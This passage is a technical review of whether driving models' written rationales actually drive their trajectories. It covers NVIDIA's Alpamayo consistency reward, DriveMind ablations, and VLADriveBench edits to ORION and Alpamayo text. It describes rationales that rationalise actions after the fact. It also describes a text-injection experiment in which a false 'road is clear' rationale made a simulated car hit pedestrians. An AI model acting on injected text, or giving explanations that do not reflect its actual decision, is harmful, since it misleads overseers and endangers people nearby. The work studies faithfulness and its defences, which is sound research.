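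During supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, the text does help the network predict the trajectory. The network learns to predict the recorded trajectory from the images and the dataset's rationale, and whoever wrote that rationale knew what the car did next. At a junction where the images don't show which way the car will go, the words "turn left" supply the direction. The stated cause adds less information, because step 3 restricts it to things already in view. The trajectory therefore probably depends more on the stated maneuver than on the stated cause, but this is an inference from the training procedure, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

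NVIDIA tested whether models that write rationales drive better. It compared three versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on difficult recorded scenes. Each version produced six trajectories per scene and was scored on the average displacement error of the trajectory closest to the human driver's path. The error was 0.994 metres for the version that produced only trajectories, 0.928 for the one that first listed basic movements such as "steer left", and 0.868 for the one that wrote full rationales. About half the improvement therefore came from stating the movements without giving reasons for them.

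Results were less clear in closed-loop simulation, where the model's actions affect what happens next. Across 75 difficult scenarios, the model with rationales left the road in 11% of cases, against 17% for the trajectory-only model. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but this difference could be due to chance, since the margins of error were two and three percentage points. The average distance between incidents, excluding close encounters that were not the car's fault, was nearly equal at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

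Even a large improvement would not show that the decoder uses the text. Learning to write rationales may improve the network's representations of the images, and the decoder can use those directly.

### Three rewards

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning is not enough, because the model may mention causes that are not in the scene and nothing explicitly requires the trajectory to match the text. In one example at a stop sign, the rationale correctly described the car accelerating after it stopped, but in the trajectory the car stopped halfway and never resumed.

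NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of rationale-and-trajectory pairs for the same scene, and each pair *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*, where *r̄* is the group's average reward, and training gives more weight to pairs with a higher advantage. If four pairs receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5 and their advantages are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A penalty keeps the model close to its supervised version.

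The reward has three parts, one of which measures reasoning quality. For this part, a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 receives the latest camera images, the dataset's rationale and the new rationale, and scores the new one from 0 to 5. A 5 means the new rationale fully agrees with the dataset's on both behaviour and causes. The grader does not receive the trajectory, so this reward favours text that a labeller would have written about the recorded drive, regardless of the trajectory the model produces.

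For the trajectory, the model loses reward for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerk, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration.

The consistency reward links the two outputs. A program computes it as follows:

1. Convert the trajectory into basic movements, such as "gentle decelerate" and "go straight", covering both speed and steering.
2. Parse the rationale to find the behaviour it describes.
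3. Use fixed rules to compare the two, separately for speed and for steering.
4. Give a reward of 1 if both match. Otherwise give 0, including when the program cannot find a recognised decision in the text.

A rationale of "nudge left" therefore scores 0 if the path curves right. *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, by dedarrow, reported this mismatch in the first released Alpamayo model.

Wang and colleagues tested combinations of rewards on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The scores below are for the most likely of six generated outputs per scene:

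| Training | Displacement error | Reasoning score (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

NVIDIA highlights relative gains of 45% in reasoning quality (from 3.1 to 4.5) and 37% in consistency (from 0.62 to 0.85). At 0.85, about one output in seven still failed the consistency check.

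Training with the reasoning reward alone greatly improved the grader's scores for the text, but consistency fell and the trajectories became slightly less accurate. This suggests that the supervised model's trajectories depended only loosely on its rationales, because otherwise better text should have led to better trajectories. However, the extra training may also have changed the network in other ways.

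### Why a prediction earns the same reward

Wang and colleagues say that the consistency reward makes the model's actions "faithfully" follow its reasoning. But the program that assigns the reward checks only whether the two are consistent, so text that predicts an action the model has already chosen can earn the same reward.

Take the crosswalk scene again, with the car at 8 metres per second. Suppose that in model A the decoder relies on the rationale. In model B, the van's brake lights determine the trajectory directly, before the first word, and the language model predicts the slowing and adds a likely reason. The positions below are in metres after one, two, three and four seconds:

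| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "Slow for the pedestrian" | "Slow for the pedestrian" |
| Trajectory | 7, 12, 15, 16 | 7, 12, 15, 16 |
| Speed and steering in the trajectory | Decelerate, go straight | Decelerate, go straight |
| Consistency reward | 1 | 1 |
| Trajectory if the text becomes "road clear, keep speed" | 8, 16, 24, 32 | 7, 12, 15, 16 |

The two models differ only in the last row, and the reward doesn't use that row because training never swaps the text. Model B also names the wrong cause, but the consistency program doesn't detect this because it compares only maneuvers. The reasoning reward wouldn't correct the error either if the labeller had also written "pedestrian".

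When the text and the trajectory disagree, the model can earn the consistency reward by changing either one. If it writes "keep speed" but plans to slow down, it can learn to keep its speed or to write "slow down". In NVIDIA's experiment, adding this reward cut the displacement error from 2.19 to 1.92 metres while the reasoning score stayed at 4.5, so training changed the trajectories as well as the text. The trajectories may have moved towards the text, or both outputs may have improved because they share much of the same network.

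Alpamayo 2 Super, a later model, has a labelling mode that takes a scene and the car's future path and writes a rationale for that path. For clips without a recorded future, NVIDIA provides code in which the model first predicts a path and then receives it as input, as if the car had driven it. The resulting rationale can't have influenced the path, but it would still get the full consistency reward if it described the maneuver correctly.

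### Which released models had which training

Outside researchers have not tested the model in NVIDIA's reward experiment. The first public version, which has 10 billion parameters, came out in December 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025). NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the guide to its code, states that this version had no reinforcement learning. NVIDIA renamed it from Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, so a paper that reports testing a model under either name tested one that never received the consistency reward.

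Version 1.5 was the first public Alpamayo model trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026). NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* credits the reinforcement learning with improvements in areas including reasoning quality, trajectory accuracy and alignment.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
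| Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1) | December 2025 | 10 billion | No |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | August 2026 | 34 billion | Yes |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | Yes, in closed-loop simulation |

Researchers at Stanford have since compared Alpamayo 1 with 1.5, which gives some indication of what reinforcement learning changed. But version 1.5 also has a newer language model and accepts navigation instructions, so reinforcement learning may not account for all the differences. The benchmark table in NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the family, covers trajectory error, reasoning scores, question answering and simulated driving, but not consistency.

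Reinforcement learning also doesn't always reward agreement between the text and the trajectory. In a guide to further training version 1.5 in simulation, NVIDIA suggests a starting reward that adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions, for leaving the road, and for distance from the recorded path, but has no term for the rationale. Training with only this reward might improve the driving while making the text and trajectory less consistent, much as the reasoning reward alone lowered consistency in the earlier experiment.

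### From cloud models to cars

The Alpamayo models published through August 2026 were meant to run in data centres. Carmakers can use their outputs or internal representations to train smaller models that run in vehicles. NVIDIA promotes the rationales as a way for developers to connect what a model observed with the action it selected. For a production car, that connection would have to hold in the smaller model, which could learn to copy the larger model's rationales and trajectories without learning any dependence between them.

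Alpamayo 2 Edge is small enough to run in a car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it writes a rationale only when needed, to save computing time. In Wang and colleagues' timing test of the original design, writing a 40-token rationale took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed to produce a trajectory. On routine stretches, when Alpamayo 2 Edge writes no rationale, its trajectory has to come from the other inputs, and there is no explanation to check.

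NVIDIA used another model, AlpaJudge, to score the Edge model's rationales during development and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA calibrated AlpaJudge against human judgements, so training on its rewards should make the rationales more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

No source confirms that a car on sale runs an Alpamayo model. In August 2026, NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with Alpamayo-derived models around late 2026 or early 2027. In October, Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended their partnership and named the "Alpamayo Stack" as software for future driver assistance and automated driving. Zurvas (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* that the companies gave no car models or dates.

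## DriveMind: training driving models with and without reasoning

NVIDIA's comparisons did not show whether a model drives better because it uses its rationale or because learning to write one improves the rest of the network. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same model with and without reasoning, camera images, and data about the car's motion and route. A model without reasoning drove as well as one with it, and so did a model with neither reasoning nor images.

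### A dataset with removable inputs

Song and colleagues built a dataset called DriveMind from about 50,000 samples of nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each sample has images from eight cameras, taken at the same moment, and a text prompt with the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a navigation target further along the route. The model writes a rationale and then a trajectory for the next three seconds. Because the inputs are separate, Song and colleagues could leave any of them out.

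The rationales describe the lanes, lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, and end with a driving decision. GPT-4.1 wrote them after receiving the recorded facts of the scene and the path the human driver went on to take, so they have the same hindsight problem as BDD-X. The problem is harder to see here because the prompt told GPT-4.1 to sound predictive and not to report the known future. Human reviewers checked 5,000 samples and rejected two, but they judged accuracy, logic and consistency with the driver's path, not whether the stated cause was the real one. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) avoids this problem by deriving each rationale from the state of the planning program that produced the trajectory.

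### Driving without reasoning or images

The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model, and tested it on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely a trajectory matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the model drives in a simulation where other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. It loses points for faults such as causing collisions or leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the results below are for a three-second horizon.

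| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Final displacement error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, motion and route data | 92.56 | 92.38 | 1.02 m | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 1.02 m | 2.55% |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.98 m | 2.45% |
| Reasoning, images, and the data without the past three seconds | 82.82 | 87.93 | 2.08 m | 5.09% |
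| Reasoning and images only | 54.56 | 79.19 | 4.60 m | 6.58% |

The first three models are nearly indistinguishable. A second base model, LLaVA-1.6, gave a similar result, with a closed-loop score of 91.32 with everything and 92.87 with only the motion and route data. Song and colleagues also count OmniDrive as support, but its rationale never feeds into its trajectory, so it doesn't test whether a model uses its text.

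The pattern also held in harder scenes, such as turns and lane changes, where the model with only motion and route data had an open-loop score of 91.53, against 91.31 for the model with everything. These results therefore don't support Jia and Mu's finding that a language model's answers depend more on its reasoning when questions are harder. But these scenes are hard only by the standards of ordinary recorded driving.

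### The decoupling hypothesis

Based on these results, Song and colleagues hypothesize that models trained with current methods produce reasoning as a by-product and do not use it to get from the scene to the trajectory. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

The best argument for this view is that a model learns to use its rationale only if doing so makes its trajectories more accurate. If the car's motion and route already determine nearly the whole trajectory, even an accurate rationale adds almost nothing. The model still learns to write good rationales because training rewards that separately. If this is right, the disconnect between rationale and trajectory is a predictable result of the training method, and better explanations in the dataset would not remove it.

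Song and colleagues also trained a model to write rationales and then plan from them. Its closed-loop score was 91.45, which fell to 74.62 without the motion and route data. They also used reinforcement learning that, like NVIDIA's, compares a group of outputs for the same scene. This raised the original Qwen-VL's closed-loop score from 36.99 to 84.51, but a version without the motion and route data reached only 55.44. When they applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already learned to reason, its score fell from 92.38 to 91.74.

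In a further run, Song and colleagues rewarded rationales for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered in the scene. The rationales came to mention more than 70% of these on average, but the reward did not make the trajectory depend on what they said. In a separate test, the model remained about as sensitive to false motion data as before.

Unlike NVIDIA's consistency reward, none of these rewards scored agreement between the text and the trajectory. The runs therefore do not support Song and colleagues' broader claim that the disconnect is fundamental to current reinforcement learning.

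### What the missing data would have told the model

The fall in the open-loop score from 92.56 to 54.56 is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because images from a single moment do not show how fast the car is going. A model that misjudges its speed by 1.5 metres per second will misplace the car by 4.5 metres after three seconds, close to the 4.60 metres in the table.

The images also often don't show where the car is supposed to go. Without the data, the open-loop score fell to 27.48 for lane changes and 36.94 for the start of left turns. Missing information about which way to turn would explain the larger falls in hard scenes more simply than Song and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the model relies more on shortcuts there.

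The comparison also lacks a model that has images but no reasoning, motion data or route data. Comparing that model with the one in the last row would show whether reasoning helps when the motion and route data are missing. The experiment shows only that reasoning adds almost nothing when the model already has the car's motion and route.

### How far extrapolation gets a car

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a simple cue that works on its training and test data instead of learning the intended skill. The car's own motion is a well-known shortcut in driving. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, gave a small network the car's past motion and no camera images. Its average error on the nuScenes dataset was about 20% lower than that of planners that used perception. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023),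 in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, attributed this result partly to how simple most nuScenes driving is. Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Drive-R1*, later reported that vision-language models for driving also rely on past motion.

One of DriveMind's samples shows why the shortcut works. A car is going round a gentle left-hand bend at 3.72 metres per second, where the speed limit is 3.24. Driving straight at the same speed for three seconds would leave it 2.6 metres from where the human driver ended up. If it kept turning at its average rate over the past three seconds, the gap would be 1.2 metres. If it also slowed steadily to the speed limit, the gap would be 0.6 metres. None of these predictions requires looking at the road. The reasoning model's average error at three seconds was 1.02 metres.

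Even GPT-4.1's rationale for this sample says the car should keep moving left "as demonstrated by recent velocity changes". If a model wrote that and then extrapolated the car's recent motion, that part of the explanation would accurately describe what the model did, whether or not the trajectory depended on the text.

Longer simulations give extrapolation less of an advantage. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested small networks on nuPlan. The networks received the car's own state and, in some versions, the centre line of its route, but no information about other road users. They scored between 69 and 86 in open-loop tests, but only 34 to 53 in nuPlan's usual 15-second closed-loop simulation, where small errors accumulated until the car left the road. DriveMind's closed-loop scores above 92 cover only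 three seconds, so they do not show that a model without images could keep driving safely or that reasoning would remain useless over a longer drive.

### Giving the model false motion data

To test reliance on the car's motion without training another model, Song and colleagues changed the data in the prompt and left the images alone. In the first test, they added a false sideways velocity equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed *v*. They then compared how far the end of the trajectory moved with how far the false velocity alone would carry the car in *T* seconds:

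ratio = distance the end point moved / (δ · *v* · *T*)

At 9 metres per second, a 10% offset is 0.9 metres per second, which would carry the car 2.7 metres sideways in three seconds. A ratio of 1 means the end point moved as far as simple extrapolation would take it. A planner that corrected the drift by steering back into its lane would have a ratio below 1.

Across 300 scenarios, Song and colleagues tested the reasoning model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. A 2% offset moved the end point by 0.55 metres on average, with a ratio of 1.00. A 10% offset moved it by 5.89 metres, with a ratio of 2.17, meaning the model went more than twice as far off course as extrapolation would have taken it. This may be because sideways motion in training usually meant that the car was starting a turn or a lane change, which would carry it further than a steady drift, but they did not test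 this. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that they had not trained for the task, the end point moved by 2.55 metres, with a ratio of 1.35.

Some reaction to the false data is reasonable, because a car's speed sensors are normally more reliable than a guess from a photograph, and images from one moment cannot show that a velocity is false. More images may not solve the problem. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave vision-language models a false speed for the car, and their predictions largely followed it, even when they had five frames showing its actual motion.

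The rationale stayed the same while the trajectory changed, which is what matters for faithfulness. In one example, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians around. The rationale still correctly said to remain stopped, but the false velocity made the model plan a swerve to the side.

The second test mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The car's current state and the images stayed the same. The planned maneuver consistently changed direction with the mirrored path. In every output that Song and colleagues inspected by hand, the text and the trajectory contradicted each other. For example, the text gave reasons for a left turn, but the planned trajectory turned right.

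This is the paper's clearest evidence that the model can ignore its own rationale. It shows that the model follows the car's past motion when the rationale conflicts with it. The two usually agree in ordinary driving, and the test does not measure whether the rationale has a smaller influence then.

### Changing the text of one trained model

Manalu and colleagues object that the training comparisons do not change what a fixed model has written about a given scene. A model trained without reasoning may reach the same score in a different way, so matching scores are weak evidence about whether a model trained with reasoning depends on it.

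Song and colleagues partly answer this objection in their November 2026 revision. They took the trained reasoning model, replaced the driving decision in its rationale with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it go on to generate the trajectory. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. If the trajectories had followed the new decisions, the scores should have fallen much further. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene had just as little effect.

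The edit left the rest of the rationale in place, including its description of the road and other vehicles. It also left the motion and route data, which can determine most of a three-second trajectory on their own. Repeating the edit on the model without those data would be more informative, because that model has fewer other inputs to rely on. Song and colleagues also report only average scores, which can hide small shifts or a few scenes where the text mattered a lot. *VLADriveBench* (2026) and Manalu and colleagues edit the rationales of other driving models.

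Song and colleagues also measured attention weights. In the final layer, 26.97% of the trajectory tokens' attention went to the motion and route data, 19.37% to the rationale and 1.82% to the images. In the earlier layers they measured, the rationale received more attention than the data. But a high weight need not mean influence, as Kim and colleagues conceded, and the results with replaced decisions suggest that the rationale does not matter much.

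The way GPT-4.1 wrote the rationales also limits how far the hypothesis applies. GPT-4.1 had access to the driver's path, so its decisions were a reliable guide to the trajectory in training, but the motion and route data gave the model most of the same information more precisely. Rationales might have more effect if they included inferences missing from the other inputs, such as which car should go first at a blocked junction.

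### The same shortcut in Alpamayo

Unlike Song and colleagues' models, Alpamayo 1.5 receives several frames from each camera, but like them, it also receives the car's recent motion. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) compares six current models, including AutoVLA and two versions of Alpamayo, and all of them receive the car's past motion, its current velocity and acceleration, or both.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed or changed one input to Alpamayo 1.5 at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, while swapping the rationale had the smallest effect of any change. The gap was about as large in another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement.

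Past motion should have a large effect on any sensible plan, so Cercola and colleagues also tested whether the model responded adequately to a stationary obstacle in its lane. In simulated scenes, they could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images. Yet when the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model often braked too late, and its planned path hit the obstacle in every scene.

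In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of rationales that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test does not isolate the effect of the text. It does show that the rationales can change greatly while the planned braking barely changes.

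## VLADriveBench: replacing the rationale while the car drives in simulation

Song and colleagues edited text from a model they had trained. In June 2026, researchers at Uber's AV Labs published *VLADriveBench*, which makes similar edits to text from models released by other groups and measures which way each trajectory moves. In some runs, the car kept driving with the replacement text, so the effects of the edits could build up.

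VLADriveBench tested ORION, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. All the tests ran in the CARLA simulator. ORION was trained on data from CARLA, while the Alpamayo models were trained on recordings of real roads.

### How ORION's text reaches its planner

At each step, ORION's language model answers three questions in writing: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do and why. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next question. In a fourth round, the language model processes the camera images, a memory of earlier frames and the three answers, and produces a single planning token *s*, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, write the process in two steps:

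*s* ~ p(*s* | scene, history, question, answers)

*a* ~ p(*a* | *s*)

In the second step, a separate generator turns *s* into the trajectory *a*. The generator doesn't receive the text, so the text can affect the trajectory only by changing *s*, which also contains information that the language model took from the images. Depending on how the model was trained, the answers could affect *s* a lot or hardly at all.

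ORION can also drive without writing anything. Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman (2026), in *Orion-Lite*, report that models of this kind usually drive in a "direct" mode, which skips the written answers to save time. They also replaced ORION's 7-billion-parameter language model with a small decoder that uses no text, and the driving score on a CARLA benchmark rose from 77.7 to 80.6. Good driving on that benchmark therefore doesn't require the text, though the text might still affect the trajectory when ORION writes it.

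### Putting new text into the models

Uber's researchers had ORION generate its answers at every step, then replaced them with their own before the planning round. For Alpamayo, they replaced the rationale and reran the language model over the new text, so that the trajectory decoder received the same keys and values it would have if the model had generated that text. The images and other inputs stayed the same.

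As a control, VLADriveBench reinserted each model's own text using the same procedure. Alpamayo's trajectories did not change. ORION's changed by less than 0.002 metres at three seconds, probably because of rounding on the graphics processor. When Alpamayo 1.5 drove for 5.9 seconds with its own text reinserted, it ended up an average of 0.6 metres behind the comparison runs, and the range of uncertainty around that average just reached zero.

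The control rules out faults in the procedure as an explanation for larger effects. The model could still be reacting to unfamiliar wording, so Manalu and colleagues compared their edits with paraphrases.

Most of the replacements took place on two empty roads, one suburban and one urban with a traffic light fixed on green. The car had no good reason to brake on either road, which made the effect of the text easier to see.

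### What the text and the driving looked like before any edits

The researchers first observed the unedited models in scenes with one important feature each: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three general-purpose language models labelled each rationale by majority vote, and their labels matched a human annotator's almost perfectly on 200 samples.

To measure agreement, the researchers compared the change of speed described in the text with the target speed derived from the trajectory. They resolved unclear cases in the models' favour. If a car is travelling at 7 metres per second and its target is 6.8, the difference is under 10%, so the action counts as both keeping speed and slowing down. A target of 6 counts only as slowing down. They then averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light would not dominate the score.

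These are the rates of agreement when the car was 10 to 20 metres from the feature:

| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 82% | 100% | 99% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94% | 59% | 56% |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100% | 50% | 82% |
| Red light | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Green light | 84% | 86% | 55% |
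| Stop sign | 74% | 92% | 100% |

ORION's driving matched its text more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did in 12 of the 20 combinations of scene and distance, and less often in seven. ORION's rate of agreement never fell below 74%. On this evidence alone, ORION's text would seem the better guide to what the car does.

Uber's researchers attribute Alpamayo's low rates partly to timing. The model brakes early and is already moving very slowly well before it reaches the obstacle, but it continues to generate text about needing to slow down.

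The measure may also be unfair to Alpamayo. At speeds between 2 and 4 metres per second, Alpamayo 1.5's target speed was within 10% of its current speed in all but one of 2,125 cases, whether the text called for speeding up or slowing down. Agreement between text and action therefore depended on whether the target was slightly above or below the current speed. The researchers also used different controllers to derive the target speeds of ORION and Alpamayo, which could account for some of the gap.

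ORION's text described the scene much less reliably. When a pedestrian was in the lane, it mentioned things that weren't there in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. These figures exclude a phantom car 30 metres ahead that ORION habitually reported. When the car was within 10 metres of a red light and the text mentioned the light, it got the colour right only 54% of the time. ORION's text also contradicted itself in 14.3% of the 126 outputs that the researchers checked by hand, while the rate for Alpamayo was below 0.2%.

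ORION's text could therefore be wrong about the scene and still match the driving, which already suggests that the driving depended on something other than the text's description of the scene.

### ORION reacts to words but not to their meaning

To find text that would slow ORION down, the researchers took a set of ORION's own answers that had made it brake. When they used these answers at every step of another run, the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average. Yet the action given in these answers was to keep speed. The answers also listed a stationary car ahead, then gave the absence of other vehicles as a reason to continue.

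The researchers then shuffled the words, which destroyed the grammar and most of the meaning. The shuffled text shortened the distance by 0.429 metres, almost exactly as much as the original. Finally, they replaced every word with "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's descriptions of that road. This shortened the distance by 0.846 metres, nearly twice as much as the coherent answers.

Tests with more runs gave similar results. The distances below are averages over nine runs, and the speeds come from three further runs in which the car drove under the replaced text:

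| Text given to ORION | Change in planned three-second distance | Average speed when driving |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 0 m | 6.45 m/s |
| The answers that had made it brake | −0.426 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.417 m | 5.41 m/s |
| Stop, a pedestrian is blocking the lane | +0.187 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Stop, the light is red | +0.220 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.172 m | 6.35 m/s |
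| "Depicts" 3 times in each answer | +0.232 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "Depicts" 100 times in each answer | −1.220 m | 4.17 m/s |
| "Depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.716 m | 3.53 m/s |

Warnings about a pedestrian or a red light made the car drive faster. The instruction to accelerate lengthened individual plans, but the car drove slightly slower than usual. The number of repetitions had a much larger effect than anything the researchers wrote about the road.

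This effect of length also makes the warnings harder to interpret. They were shorter than the answers that had made ORION brake, and short strings of "depicts" also sped the car up. The warnings' meaning might have had a small braking effect that their shortness outweighed. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare warnings and all-clear messages of equal length. Even so, an explanation does little to help people understand the car's driving if its meaning affects the driving less than its length does.

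Uber's researchers found that the meaning of ORION's text has no detectable effect in the expected direction. They call the text "epiphenomenal", a by-product with no causal role, which is slightly too strong because the text clearly affects the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues, using real street scenes, likewise found that ORION reacted more to missing or filler text than to changed meaning.

### Alpamayo 1.5 follows the meaning

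Alpamayo 1.5 responded very differently on the same urban road. The text "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.346 metres. The same sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.391 metres, and an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear lengthened it by 0.083 metres. These are averages over seven runs. On the suburban road, the three changes were −0.334, −0.328 and +0.233 metres.

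A reaction to unfamiliar text could explain a change in one direction, but it would not easily explain why all the instructions moved the plan in the correct direction on both roads.

The effect was much larger when the car drove under the replaced text:

| Text given to Alpamayo 1.5 | After 2 seconds | After 4 seconds | After 5.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for the pedestrian | 1.6 m behind | 7.7 m behind | 14.9 m behind |
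| Stop for the stationary car | 2.1 m behind | 10.2 m behind | 20.1 m behind |

The 20.1 metres are about a third of the length of the route. After two seconds, the car was already about five times as far behind as the change in a single two-second plan would suggest. Feedback probably explains this. Once the text slows the car a little, the car's recent motion also indicates a lower speed, which Cercola and colleagues found very strongly affects this model's plans. The instruction to accelerate had no clear effect in these runs, perhaps because the car was already driving normally on a clear road.

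On the suburban road, the unedited model got stuck in all four runs, while its rationales mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the rationale was replaced with the instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time. This evidence is useful because the mistakes were the model's own. It suggests that the invented obstacles helped hold the car back, although a strong instruction to accelerate might also have overcome some other cause.

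Alpamayo 1 reacted in the same directions but more weakly. Text about a pedestrian shortened its plan by 0.043 metres, about an eighth of the effect in version 1.5, and text about a car shortened it by 0.066 metres, about a sixth of the effect. Uber's researchers attribute version 1.5's stronger reactions to its reinforcement learning, though the two versions also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data.

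### How agreement and causation came apart

The text and trajectories used to train ORION had a common source. Fu and colleagues created the text by giving a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, the car's next speed and steering decisions and asking it to explain them. ORION's planner learned to reproduce the recorded trajectory. The images were enough for both tasks, so ORION's text and trajectory could agree even if the planner ignored the text. In the second of three training stages, ORION also learned trajectories without any of the questions and answers.

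Alpamayo 1.5 shows the reverse, in which text influences an action but does not match it. Suppose the images alone would lead a car to speed up by 0.5 metres per second, and the text "slow for the pedestrian" reduces this by 0.2. The car still speeds up, by 0.3, so its action contradicts the text even though the text affected it. An observer sees only the final action and cannot tell how much each input contributed.

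Low agreement is therefore poor evidence that the text has no effect on the driving. Agreement still matters for predicting what the car will do. A passenger could predict ORION's next move fairly well from its text if nobody had tampered with the text and the scenes resembled those in its training.

### A real pedestrian and a message that the road is clear

In the test most relevant to safety, the researchers placed an obstacle on the road and continuously replaced Alpamayo 1.5's own text with a rationale to accelerate because the road was clear. The car had stopped every time when the model used its own text.

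| Obstacle | Collisions with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 runs |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 runs |
| Stopped car blocking the lane | 0 of 4 runs |

The false sentence made the car drive into the pedestrian, even though the images showed the pedestrian throughout. The same sentence had no effect for the stopped car.

Uber's researchers attribute the difference to visual salience, or how strongly an object stands out in the images. They argue that the text can override a weak visual signal but not a strong one. The difference between the pedestrians and the stopped car fits this explanation, but the difference between the two pedestrian positions is a single run, which could easily be chance. A pedestrian also differs from a car in more than salience, and the researchers did not vary size, distance or contrast separately.

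Salience also can't explain every case in which Alpamayo 1.5 ignores its text. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave the model contradictory rationales for one real street scene. Its trajectory stayed the same whichever input they masked. One scene is not enough to overturn Uber's result, but it shows that the model's text is not always "strongly causal", as Uber described it.

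### A rationale that can steer the car can also mislead it

Uber's researchers infer from these results a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. If a model's text affects its driving, people can learn something from the text and correct the car by editing it, but a false statement can cause a crash. False statements do less harm when the text has little effect, but then the text doesn't explain the driving.

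*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports both sides of this tradeoff in a simulated robot arm that writes out its reasoning before it moves. When the instruction named the wrong object, supplying the correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the arm's success rate. Naming the wrong object in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points when the instruction was right.

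ORION is a poor example of a robust model. A false claim that a pedestrian is ahead makes it drive faster instead of stopping, and a long enough string of meaningless words slows it drastically. Its trajectory depends on accidental features of the wording rather than on what the text means. A model can evidently lack both faithfulness and robustness, so giving up one does not guarantee the other.

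The tradeoff also applies only to text that influences the driving. An explainer that cannot affect the driving, like the one Kim and colleagues built, may write false sentences, but they cannot cause a crash.

For models whose text does affect the driving, Uber's researchers suggest catching invented objects before the text reaches the trajectory decoder, or limiting the text's influence on safety-critical decisions. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes TRUST, a monitor that takes the first approach. It uses the images and a partly written rationale to predict whether the finished reasoning will be correct, before the model acts and while the text can still be corrected. Such a monitor would need to be most reliable where the images are hardest to interpret, because false text did the most damage in those scenes in Uber's test.

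Limiting the text's influence also has a drawback. If a separate safety system stops the car for a pedestrian regardless of the text, the text no longer causes the stop. The text could still describe the cause accurately, but developers would have to test that separately.

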